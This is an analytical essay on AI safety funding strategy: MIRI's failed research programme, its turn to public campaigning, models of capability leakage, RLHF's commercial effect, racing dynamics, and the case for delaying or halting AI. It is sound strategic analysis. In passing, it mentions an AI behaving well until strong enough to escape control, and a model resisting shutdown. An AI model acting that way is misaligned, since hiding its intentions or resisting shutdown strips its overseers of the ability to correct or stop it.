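The programme that began in 2017 aimed to find a new way of building AI. Today's systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a network little by little to reduce its errors. These systems work, but their makers don't understand much of what goes on inside them. Soares hoped to find practical foundations for an AI that people could align and that did not depend on gradient descent.

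By late 2019 MIRI's staff thought they were making steady progress but were disappointed with the concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. They doubted the project partly because they thought AI might arrive too soon for a slow programme to matter, even if it was making progress.

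Some of the researchers left, some tried to rescue the project and others began new experiments. MIRI's smaller programmes continued, producing mathematical papers and a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. Soares's verdict therefore applies to MIRI's largest research effort but not to all of its research.

MIRI kept most of this work secret by default, for fear of helping people build dangerous AI sooner. That makes the failure much less useful to others, who can't avoid repeating failed approaches they don't know about. Under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a commenter was still asking for a breakdown of projects, costs, working hours and effects. A MIRI employee replied that fear of speeding up AI was not why MIRI published no exhaustive list of outputs and budgets. Outsiders have little information with which to judge Soares's three explanations.

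Donors could not have foreseen the failure from Open Philanthropy's grants either. MIRI had already received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020 when it announced that its main research project had largely failed. A funder who renews a grant may know more than the public, but a growing budget is poor evidence that the research is working.

### Why MIRI turned to the public

Bourgon gave two reasons for the 2023 change. MIRI's leaders had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had been more receptive than they expected.

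The loss of hope at MIRI had begun well before ChatGPT, but OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made it worse for some staff. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, the median estimate was that AI as capable as people would arrive in nine years. Its leaders also thought that most other safety researchers were avoiding the hardest parts of the problem. They moved money to policy without expecting it to work. Bourgon called it very unlikely to save humanity, but thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

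MIRI's staff disagreed about how hopeless research was. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should not attempt alignment until they had found ways to make humans more intelligent. Others at MIRI were much more optimistic. In the discussion of Bourgon's post, one employee said their support for government intervention depended heavily on the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time. A donor who rejects that premise therefore has little reason to copy MIRI's change of direction.

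The evidence that the public was receptive was encouraging but limited. In 2023 an article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum by asking those present, including Bourgon, how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. These events show that people were paying attention, but an international agreement would require much more than attention.

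Later evidence is mixed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, had found that people ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, below job losses and harm to human relationships. That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders said the Senate had not seriously discussed the threat, as quoted in MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). But in September a resignation post by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). MIRI reports that heads of AI companies and over a thousand employees have since called for a possible slowdown.

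MIRI was probably right that the public could become interested, but it's much harder to say how much of that interest MIRI caused. ChatGPT, warnings from famous scientists and Coxon's resignation all reached enormous audiences without costing MIRI anything. A donor to MIRI's campaign needs to know how much interest it can add beyond what such events generate.

### Where the money went

MIRI grew more than fourfold between 2015 and 2020. Its 2015 summer fundraiser raised $631,957 from 263 donors, and Soares (2015) called it MIRI's biggest ever. The figures below for 2020 and 2022 come from MIRI (2025), and those for 2024 and 2025 come from MIRI's audited accounts.

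| Year | Spending | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.65 million | Mathematical research |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Engineering-heavy research, with the team at its largest |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Search for a new plan |
| 2024 | $6.5 million | Policy and communications, though research still took half the money |
| 2025 | $7.7 million | Policy and communications, with half the money going to outreach |
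| 2026 (planned) | $8 million | Policy and communications |

MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025* shows that its spending changed quickly to match the new strategy. Between 2024 and 2025, spending on research fell from $3.2 million to $1.8 million, while spending on outreach rose from $1.8 million to $3.8 million. Advertising rose from $250 to $350,309. The 2025 research figure overstates spending on direct research, because it includes most of MIRI's work on how governments could enforce a halt.

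MIRI's staff changed as well. In 2016 it hoped for a budget of $3–4 million, enough for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. By late 2025 it had about seven people in communications, including Soares and Yudkowsky. Harlan Stewart, who writes its newsletter, announced in 2024 that a new governance research team had two members and hoped to have five to eight by the end of the year. Stewart (2025), in *MIRI Newsletter 124*, welcomed a data scientist and a former Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council.

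Earlier donations paid for much of this. In late 2024 MIRI had about $16 million in reserve, largely because of the support it received in 2020 and 2021. It did not know whether people who had funded alignment research would also fund a campaign. Anyone who gave it general support in 2020 was backing the team's future judgement as well as its research, and some of that money may have been spent on promoting a book.

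Many of the old donors stayed. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 people gave $1.8 million to the 2025 appeal, and that 155 returning donors provided 62% of it. A matching grant brought the total to $3.4 million, well short of the $6 million target. Then Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Together these gifts cover about two years of planned spending. MIRI publishes daily news and commentary on AI, drafts international agreements and calls for a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI. It also supports a small amount of alignment research.

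### Should researchers become campaigners?

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research when it announced the new strategy, recorded her disagreement in a footnote to Bourgon's post. She accepted that MIRI could help with a push for regulation in the short term. In the longer term she thought research was its comparative advantage, the work where it could do the most good relative to other organisations. Few of the many groups that can run a campaign had spent 20 years thinking about how a very capable AI might go wrong.

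She wanted MIRI to change its approach, and she wanted more experiments and more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards based on sound measurements. She thought strong scientific arguments addressed to government advisers and AI companies were needed more than philosophical arguments addressed to the public. She also expected more from influencing the companies than from substantial regulation within one to three years.

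MIRI partly followed Thiergart's advice. Its governance researchers study questions such as how to monitor the computer chips that train AI, and in 2026 they had six papers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. But most of the new money went to outreach. The book by Yudkowsky and Soares reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, which suggests they had more talent for campaigning than her argument implied. MIRI says members of Congress told it the book had influenced their thinking, but it doesn't yet claim that this has led to action.

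A commenter on the EA Forum version of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* distinguished what MIRI should do, given its particular strengths, from what would reduce AI risk most overall. This matters to donors because the right choice may be campaigning for two well-known authors who have been giving warnings for 20 years, but research for a young mathematician with no public profile.

### The problem, the method or the team?

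Soares's three possible explanations for the failure have different implications for donors. If the problem is too hard for anybody, they should give up on direct research, but if only MIRI's method or team was at fault, they should look for a better method or team.

Another commenter on Bourgon's post argued that the failure proves little about the problem, because perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared background assumptions. The commenter compared them to physicists in the late 19th century, who spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that supposedly carried light, because they took absolute rest for granted. Progress came suddenly when Albert Einstein dropped that assumption. The commenter wanted more people to develop their own angles on alignment, and worried about the growing push towards policy and established research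 programmes.

A simple calculation partly supports this. Suppose a donor starts with a 50% probability that alignment is hopeless for now and a 50% probability that each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success. If 15 independent attempts fail, the probability that alignment is hopeless rises to 68%. If the 15 people making the attempts think so alike that their work amounts to three independent attempts, it rises to 54%. The donor should become more pessimistic in both cases, but not nearly as pessimistic as MIRI's leaders.

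But the argument doesn't show that a solution will come in time. Einstein is famous because he succeeded, and other very able physicists spent their lives on ideas that led nowhere. MIRI's leaders could accept that alignment is solvable and still reject research as a plan if they expected the solution to take 50 years and the danger to arrive in ten.

The evidence against the method is stronger. For MIRI's plan from 2017 to work, its researchers had to discover a new way of building AI, and that AI had to compete with systems from companies spending vastly more on machine learning. In 2013 Amodei and Steinhardt had questioned the need for an entirely new design, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy's advisers gave their warning about deep learning. MIRI announced a machine-learning agenda that year, but its main effort soon went elsewhere, so a donor can learn very little from its record about the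 value of experiments on existing models.

The team is harder to judge. Karnofsky's doubts and the comparison with an unsupervised student count against it, but no other group tried the same programme with similar money, so nobody can tell whether better researchers would have succeeded or only discovered sooner that the method didn't work.

The team's clearest successes came through its influence on other people. Open Philanthropy says that informal conversations with MIRI's staff contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk, which later became one of its main funding areas. Evan Hubinger, who wrote the comparison of 11 safety proposals while at MIRI, now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. But Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. Muehlhauser had predicted in 2013 that technical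 work would attract able people, so the research may deserve some credit for the indirect benefits. But much of the persuading began before 2013, when the institute was mostly writing essays and running conferences.

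## Can direct research make matters worse?

If MIRI was right to fear that its research could help other people build dangerous AI, donating to direct research could increase AI risk. Research might also draw careful people into a race to build AI, or make an unsafe system look safe enough to release.

### How much leakage is too much?

Safety research can also help people build more powerful AI, an effect called capability leakage. Almost any insight into how an AI learns could have this effect, so a donor needs some idea of how much leakage to accept. *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (Gooen and Shovelain, 2015) offers two simple models.

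The first model starts with two amounts of research that people have yet to do. F is the amount they need to build a Friendly AI. G is the amount they need to build a general AI. If people complete G first, they get an unfriendly AI, and if they complete F first, they get a Friendly one. Two ratios follow:

friendliness ratio = F remaining ÷ G remaining

leakage ratio of a project = general AI research it produces ÷ safety research it produces

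A project helps if it completes a larger share of the remaining safety research than of the remaining general research. This happens when its leakage ratio is lower than one divided by the friendliness ratio.

In Gooen and Shovelain's example, 2,000 units of safety research and 200 units of general research remain. The friendliness ratio is 10, so the limit on leakage is 0.1. The table uses their leakage ratios for three projects, with amounts invented so that each project leaks ten units.

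| Project | Safety research | General research | Leakage ratio | Share of remaining safety research | Share of remaining general research | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat simulation | 60 | 10 | 0.17 | 3% | 5% | Harms |
| Mathematics paper | 110 | 10 | 0.09 | 5.5% | 5% | Helps |
| Technical advocacy for Friendly AI | 140 | 10 | 0.07 | 7% | 5% | Helps |

After the rat simulation, 1,940 units of safety research and 190 units of general research remain to be done, so the friendliness ratio rises to 10.2. Everyone else must produce more than 10.2 units of safety research for each unit of general research, or the unfriendly AI will come first. After the mathematics paper, the required ratio is only 9.9. The simulation therefore makes the rest of the field's job harder, even though it produces safety research.

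The second model concerns a group that tries to make sure Friendly AI comes first. The group has to finish F before the world finishes G, counting both its own research and everyone else's. If all the rates stay constant, it succeeds when, per year:

its safety research > friendliness ratio × (its leakage + others' general research) − others' safety research

Suppose the friendliness ratio is 10, and outsiders produce 20 units of general research and 40 units of safety research a year. To win, a group that leaks nothing must produce more than 10 × 20 − 40 = 160 units of safety research a year. A group that produces 200 units must leak fewer than four, a leakage ratio below 0.02. If all its projects were like the mathematics paper, each would do a little good, but the group would need to produce more than 1,760 units a year.

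In this model, leakage matters only if it reaches the people building general AI. Gooen and Shovelain therefore suggest that safety organisations could share risky results among themselves and publish the rest. This was easier to imagine in 2015 than it is now, because a safety team inside an AI company can hardly hide its results from colleagues building the next model.

Nobody can measure research in these units, so the models are more useful for comparing projects than for calculating a limit. They also assume that the first general AI determines the outcome. In the comments, a co-author called this the most controversial assumption and hoped it was false. If people have years to study and correct a working AI, research that makes it arrive sooner may also speed up safety work, because researchers will have something to test.

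A commenter who knew MIRI's research also objected that safety researchers might turn Friendly AI into an ordinary AI problem, for example by stating a goal that any good enough learning system could safely pursue. General progress would then improve the safe AI too. The reply was that finding this method would itself be F, and that leakage would matter little if F was small. The commenter still expected a dangerous period, because a safe design might need more capable AI than an unsafe one. Someone would have to develop that capability and keep it secret. The response to this was doubt that anyone could keep such a secret for more than 20 years.

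### The case of human feedback

The most important historical test of leakage is a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, published an influential version in 2017. They wanted to train an AI towards a goal that people can recognise but can't write down, since a written goal is easy to get slightly wrong. In one experiment they showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. One program learned to predict the answers, and the robot practised the movements the program rated highly.

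The same method works on a language model. People compare two answers to a question, a program learns which kind they prefer, and the model is trained to give more answers of that kind. In 2022 OpenAI reported that its raters preferred a small model trained this way to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI also used the method to train ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

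Sterri and Skjelbred say in *Automation and Its Discontents* that this and similar techniques have arguably been crucial to making AI reliably useful, and therefore to its commercial success. That success brought in money for building more powerful systems. On this view, safety researchers solved the problem that was keeping language models from becoming products.

Christiano has defended the work, arguing that without it people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would have been more sudden once they noticed. The method was also meant as a first step, since researchers can't study how human feedback fails on difficult tasks until they can make it work on easy ones.

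How much harm or good the method did depends on what would have happened otherwise. Companies badly wanted models that follow instructions, so they would have looked for some other way to get them. If they would have found one a year later, the safety researchers are responsible for only a year's acceleration of the chatbot industry and deserve only a year's credit for the safety benefits. Whether that acceleration was good or bad depends on whether safety researchers gained more from having useful models to study than they lost in time to prepare. No one can reliably measure either, so the case shows that leakage can be large, but not that the research did more harm than good.

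Companies most readily use research that improves their products, so the safety results most likely to reach a real system are often the ones most likely to make AI more capable. Companies will also tend to pay for such research themselves, as Critch expected them to do for research on reliability. A charitable donor does better to look for work that would make AI safer without making it much easier to sell, such as ways to stop a model from resisting shutdown.

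### The race to build Friendly AI

By 2004, Wei Dai was arguing that MIRI should warn people about unsafe AI instead of trying to build Friendly AI. MIRI later turned away from its plan, mainly because alignment proved so difficult. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Dai argues that the plan would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy, and that people could have known this at the time.

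His first two reasons concern what a small team could know. MIRI would have had to rely on its own new or controversial views about the nature of morality to give an AI good goals. It would also have had to find every hidden safety problem before anyone else finished an AI. Dai concludes that the project would be pointless if the team was careful, because it would never be confident enough to switch its AI on, and that any team that did switch it on would be reckless.

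He had raised the same doubt in 2013, using the example of Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction that looked excellent at first but later turned out to be incomplete. If MIRI's new ideas were of this kind, he couldn't see how its researchers would become sure of them in a few years. He also asked Yudkowsky how the rest of a team could catch the mistakes of its only philosopher.

If an AI design depends on ten new philosophical ideas, and the team is rightly 90% sure of each, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 35%, assuming the errors are independent. Dai would have been more comfortable if thousands of excellent researchers had checked the ideas over years or decades, as cryptographers publicly test a proposed standard. But a team in a secret race can't wait for such a review.

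Muehlhauser replied in 2013 that even if Friendly AI was extremely hard, an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it was surely better than one with 40. Dai disagreed, because an AI that is almost Friendly could be worse than an indifferent one. An indifferent AI might kill everyone to use their resources, while an AI with a slightly mistaken idea of human welfare might keep people alive in terrible conditions. Muehlhauser accepted that this possibility deserved more analysis. If Dai was right, partial progress on alignment doesn't always reduce harm. But the objection applies much more to an AI that acts on its own idea of the good than to one that people can correct.

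Dai's next two reasons are that success would have given a small group the power to change or destroy the world, and that most people would have refused to trust that group if they had known about the plan.

One commenter, who described the reply as about 75% honest opinion and 25% devil's advocate, thought these four problems were serious but unavoidable. The commenter argued that if somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, that project will also rely on doubtful philosophy, overlook hidden problems and concentrate power, and that even a large international project probably would. Supporters of MIRI's plan had always presented it as bad but better than the alternatives, so listing its faults isn't enough.

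This is a good reply if nobody can stop the race, but it does not justify adding another competitor. Suppose a careful company believes that its own AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that its rival's would have a 40% chance. If the company enters the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 40% to 30%. But if the extra competition makes both companies cut corners, and this adds 15 percentage points to the risk from each AI, the overall risk becomes 45%, which is higher than if the company had stayed out.

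The company may also be wrong about which of the two is more careful. A commenter in the same discussion thought nobody should build such an AI, but that it might be right to build a safe one first if someone else was going to build one anyway. Dai rejected even this, because people tend to think of themselves as careful and others as reckless. Two companies can therefore each enter the race to protect the world from the other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical study of such races, finds that a frightening accident can speed up a race if each competitor rates its own chances above its rival's.

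Not everyone agrees that MIRI intended to race. Another commenter, who had spent several hours a week with its researchers for about a decade, remembered them trying to solve alignment, build a public research field and improve the judgement of the people who would make decisions about AI. But in a video that appeared online in 2011, Yudkowsky said that someone had to build a Friendly AI and that this "someone" was the institute. Both accounts may be accurate, since the plan changed and different people at MIRI had different aims.

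### Did safety advocates start the AI companies?

Dai's fifth reason is that MIRI's plan predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. By his account, Shane Legg first heard of general AI at a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Dai also thinks the plan made it harder for people who wanted to pause AI to attract attention and money.

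The commenter who defended the plan replied that Dai had combined two different decisions. MIRI tried to build Friendly AI and also told people that superintelligence could be enormously important and dangerous, but it could have done either without the other. The commenter doubted that DeepMind's founders had feared MIRI would build superintelligence first. They had probably seen it as a safety organisation with little chance of building powerful AI, and they chose a very different technical approach.

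The distinction weakens Dai's case against direct research. A talk and an introduction to an investor are not technical results, and neither required MIRI to have a plan for building AI. The talk in 2000 is also a poor example of publicity about risk, because Yudkowsky did not yet see superintelligence as a threat.

The wider safety movement may still have made matters worse. Amodei was discussing strategy with MIRI years before he co-founded Anthropic, which is now one of the leading AI companies. The commenter agreed there was a strong initial case that publicity had brought powerful AI closer, but the same publicity helped create the field of alignment, and he was unsure which effect was larger. He still leaned towards publicity, because people whose lives are in danger should normally hear about it.

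### Repairing only the visible faults

Dai also worries that safety work could do harm even if it leaks nothing useful. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and politicians can understand it, and illegible if they are likely to miss it. They probably won't allow the release of an AI with an unsolved legible problem. Once researchers have solved all the legible problems, the leaders may release the AI while illegible ones remain.

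Suppose an AI has one visible fault and one hidden fault, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe after release. Releasing it with both faults carries a 19% risk. If researchers repair the visible fault, the risk falls to 10%. But if the company would have kept the unrepaired AI in the laboratory and releases it because of the repair, the repair raises the immediate risk from zero to 10%. The repair does more good than harm only if the company was less than about 47% likely to wait without it.

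For the research to make matters worse, the delay it prevents must also have been useful. If the company would have found its own repair a year later and released the AI with the hidden fault anyway, the researchers have only brought the danger forward by a year. Losing that year matters if somebody would have used it to discover the hidden fault, but not if everyone would have assumed there was nothing left to find.

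One response to Dai's concern is that capabilities research directly creates something dangerous, while repairing a visible fault does harm only if other people respond badly. Researchers can influence that response by publishing a list of the faults they haven't repaired or stating clearly what their tests can't detect. Donors can also pay people to look for hidden problems, which is less likely to create false confidence because it usually turns up new reasons for caution.

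### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) go further in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*. They argue that safety work could be harmful even if nobody overestimates how safe the AI is. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

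Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. If we provide safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

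It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. The paper presents this conclusion as a puzzle and invites anyone who dislikes it to say which premise is false. The argument is not against safety measures in general. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't help anyone make the scalpel more dangerous.

An optimist would reject the first premise and hope that safety improves faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for doubt. Safety measures depend on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators. Near-perfect safety requires precision, while a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. Finally, even if AI becomes equally good at protecting people and harming them, the balance will fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't establish that a failure on the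 scale described in the first premise is certain.

The second premise has a different weakness. It ranks actions by how bad the first failure is, but people should care about all the failures together. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If nobody can save the town or the city, saving the village makes the first attack worse, because it now hits the town, but still saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues agree that one should save the village, but reply that with AI nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen, and that an early disaster might lead people to prevent them.

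The argument then depends on how often early accidents prevent later ones. Suppose that without safety work an AI accident will soon kill 20,000 people, and that a second will kill a million unless the first persuades people to stop. Safety work would prevent the first accident and might prevent the second. If the first accident has a 10% chance of stopping people, the expected deaths without safety work are 20,000 + 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 920,000. Safety work leads to fewer expected deaths if it has more than an 8% chance of preventing the second accident. It isn't obvious whether the first accident or safety work is more likely to prevent the second, and neither probability can be derived from the four premises alone.

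Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne rely on a similar idea in a separate paper, *AI Survival Stories*. They suggest that it may be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for banning dangerous AI research, because people who never see the harm will become complacent. In a published reply to that paper, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come or may not be needed.

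They also doubt that it would work. Companies could describe a small accident as a technical fault they can repair, and a very large one might come too late. There may be no useful accident, because an AI could behave well until it is strong enough to escape control. People who did nothing to prevent an accident would also have trouble persuading the public that they had cared about safety.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives another reason for doubt. In its model, each competitor compares the payoff from leading the race with the payoff from following. Suppose leading is worth 100 and following nothing, and a disaster would lower both competitors' payoffs by 30. Leading is then worth 70 and following −30. If an accident convinces them that a disaster would lower payoffs by 60, the values become 40 and −60. Leading is still worth 100 more than following, so neither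 has a reason to slow down. An accident would change the race only if governments responded in a way that changed this difference, such as by making developers pay for the harm they cause.

The only direct responses to the climber argument seem to be short comments in a forum discussion of Cappelen and colleagues' abstract. One commenter asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. This is partly fair, since anyone who is certain that AI will fail has already rejected the main hope of direct research. Another pointed out that many people worried about AI, such as Yudkowsky, chiefly want to halt its development, which in the example means asking the climber to come down. A third, who had proposed alignment methods, thought the criticism applied to them, but observed that people were rushing ahead without any promising method. Refusing the climber chalk doesn't keep her near the ground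 if she will climb without it.

The third premise is therefore true of only some safety work. A method that makes an AI reliable enough to run a power grid may well allow a larger failure later. A test that leads a company to abandon a dangerous model makes the first failure less powerful, if it happens at all. Donors who find the climber argument plausible should prefer such tests to methods that mainly make products more reliable.

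### Do indirect routes have the same fault?

A donor can't avoid these risks by paying for publicity instead. Some people who hear that AI may soon be powerful enough to destroy humanity will want to own it. In the leakage table, even technical advocacy for Friendly AI leaks. As Dai describes it, the founding of DeepMind involved a talk and an introduction, which are much closer to publicity and field-building than to technical research.

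Training people can backfire as well. In 2013 Dai worried that MIRI's workshops would make talented mathematicians interested in AI, and that some would then work on making it more powerful. He doubted that MIRI could get everyone to stop if it later decided the work was harmful. Suppose a training programme sends eight people into safety research and two into building more powerful AI, and all ten are equally productive. Its leakage ratio is 0.25, so it does harm if the friendliness ratio is 10. To do good at that friendliness ratio, it would have to send fewer than one in 11 of its graduates into building more powerful AI. Graduates who would have built AI anyway shouldn't be counted as leakage, and they may be the majority of those who build it now that AI companies are rich and famous.

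An indirect plan can even depend on causing harm. Sterri and Skjelbred want workers who lose their jobs to AI to demand a ban on advanced AI research. They think this requires rapid automation, because slow change would let governments calm people with small concessions. They say this might mean supporting policies that speed up automation in the short run. They admit that mass unemployment could produce more people willing to misuse AI, bring authoritarian governments to power and increase the risk of war. Such a plan could easily do more damage than an unsuccessful research project.

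Past harm, however, is a poor guide to how much harm further spending would do. In 2000 a single talk could introduce a future founder to the idea of general AI. Today every large technology company knows about it, so another warning will bring in few new competitors. Publicity about the risk may therefore have been one of the routes most likely to speed up AI development when the field began, but one of the less likely ones now. Technical research has not changed in the same way, because a new method for controlling an AI can still make it more useful to the company that owns it.

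## Would slowing AI down do more than research?

Research and publicity can both hasten dangerous AI, so some donors would rather pay to delay it. Delay gives safety researchers more time to succeed before anyone builds an AI that could escape human control. It also gives governments more time to write rules and find people who can enforce them.

### What two extra years are worth

Suppose that safety researchers solve the problem at a constant rate of h per year, and that T years remain before dangerous AI arrives. Then:

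chance of success = 1 − exp(−hT)

Here exp(−hT) is the chance that they still haven't succeeded after T years. With h = 0.05, roughly a 5% chance of success each year, and five years left, the chance of success is 22%. Two more years raise it to 30%. Making research 40% more productive, so that h = 0.07, also raises it to 30%, because the chance depends only on hT, and 0.07 × 5 = 0.05 × 7.

| Rate of success (h) | Chance in five years | Chance in seven years | Gain from the delay |
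|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.2 points |
| 0.05 | 22% | 30% | 7 points |
| 0.2 | 63% | 75% | 12 points |
| 1 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 0.6 points |

Delay helps most if the problem is hard but solvable. A short delay and a modest increase in research are both nearly worthless if h is near zero, and neither is needed if h is very high. Someone who gives up on research because they think it is hopeless therefore has no reason to campaign for a two-year pause to help research.

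In the middle of the range, delay and research each make the other more valuable. Two more years and 40% more productive research together raise the chance from 22% to 39%, a gain slightly larger than the sum of their separate gains. A delay is equivalent to a larger increase in research when less time remains. Two years equal 40% more research if five years remain, but only 10% more if 20 remain.

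The rate is unlikely to stay constant. Some people think safety work goes best just before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers have something similar to study, so a year gained then would be worth more than a year gained now. A halt might also lower the rate by depriving researchers of newer models. If h fell to 0.02 during a two-year halt, the overall chance would be 25% instead of 30%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doesn't expect researchers to run out of material, and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" in the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if people used it for alignment.

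Companies might also catch up after a halt by using chips made during it. If they recovered one of the two lost years, the chance of success would be about 26%.

For a donor who counts only people now alive, a two-year delay could lead to the deaths of up to 1.4% of them, assuming, as before, that advanced AI would prevent every death. The seven-point gain easily outweighs this if failing to solve alignment would kill everyone. If failure has only a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, the gain is 0.7 points and the delay might not be worth it.

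### The case for an international halt

MIRI wants the major governments to agree to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon said the halt should last until people understand such systems far better and can keep them away from malicious or careless users. Yudkowsky calls for at least an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs, under an agreement that governments enforce.

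The model helps explain why MIRI asks for so much. MIRI's leaders have very little hope that researchers will solve alignment soon. At h = 0.001, the field would need about 250 years to reach the 22% chance of success it would have after five years at h = 0.05. Anyone that pessimistic should want either an open-ended halt or a way to raise h. Soares and Yudkowsky want both, since they hope cognitively enhanced people will do the research.

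An open-ended halt needs a rule for when to end it. Bourgon would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, but he admits that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to resume. Soares's proposal to work on human enhancement or whole-brain emulation during the halt partly avoids this difficulty, because officials could more easily judge whether those projects had succeeded.

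Bourgon's fallback is an "off switch", the legal and technical means to close a dangerous project or stop the whole field if governments later decide they must. Governments would need to know, for example, where the most powerful chips are and who has authority to shut a data centre. A donor can support this work without believing that governments are ready for a halt. The work is also still valuable if the donor is unsure how dangerous AI is, since nobody has to use the switch.

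A public campaign for a halt could damage its backers' credibility. One commenter worried that if MIRI based its message on the difficulty of alignment, people would stop listening to its other warnings once researchers seemed to make progress, even if the progress was illusory. Others replied that MIRI should say what it believes and accept the loss of credibility if it turns out to be wrong.

### Slowing down without a treaty

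A worldwide ban is only one way to slow AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) lists others, including reducing funding for AI in general, moving people from riskier to safer kinds of research, and stopping particular lines of work until someone can show they are safe. Developers could agree in advance on what would make them pause, and governments could restrict the supply of chips. Researchers could also publish less, as physicists did in the 1940s to keep nuclear results from Germany.

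Grace was not certain that anyone should slow AI down, but her first guess was "probably". She was bothered by a double standard. People worked on alignment for 15 years despite knowing it was extraordinarily difficult, yet dismissed slowing AI down because it would be difficult. Her complaint is fair, but it doesn't establish which of the two is harder.

She rebutted the claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology by listing cases in which people had done so out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Neglect can also hold a technology back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it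 into a drug until 1939.

These examples refute the idea that profit always wins, but they don't show how often restraint succeeds, because Grace chose them as successes. But historians may also overlook many cases of restraint, since a technology that nobody builds leaves few traces. A fairer test would include only technologies that offered a country or company a large and quick advantage. Gene editing of embryos comes closest on her list. It could make countries more competitive, yet few have pursued it, even without an explicit agreement to hold back, and China imprisoned a scientist who used it on babies. However, gene editing would take a generation to produce that advantage, while an AI model can earn money within weeks.

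Grace also pointed out that people often act the same way without a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost everyone knows it's a bad idea. If building a certain kind of AI would probably kill its builders, most of them might stop if they were well informed. This works only to the extent that builders accept the danger, and many expect to be the ones who avoid it.

### What if rivals carry on?

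The most common objection is that if careful developers or countries slow down, reckless ones will overtake them. Grace examined it with a simple game in which a player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. She then added a chance that building by either player destroys everything, in which case each player loses ten units. The table gives one player's expected payoff.

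| Who builds | No risk of disaster | 50% risk | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This player only | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| The rival only | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both | −1 | −6 | −11 |

With no risk of disaster, the player does better by building no matter what the rival does, which makes the game an arms race. If disaster is certain, building is always worse. At a 50% risk, the player should do whatever the rival does, and with these payoffs the same is true of any risk between 45% and 90%.

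In the game, losing to a rival is as bad as extinction. Under that assumption, this would seem to be an arms race, since Grace reported that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5–10%. If extinction is instead ten times worse than losing, a loss of 100 units, building alone stops being worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 8%, while the upper limit stays at 90%. A country that puts the risk at 10% would then have no reason to start a race, but would have a reason to join one. It would need confidence that the other side has stopped, so inspectors and chip monitoring may do more good than further argument about the danger.

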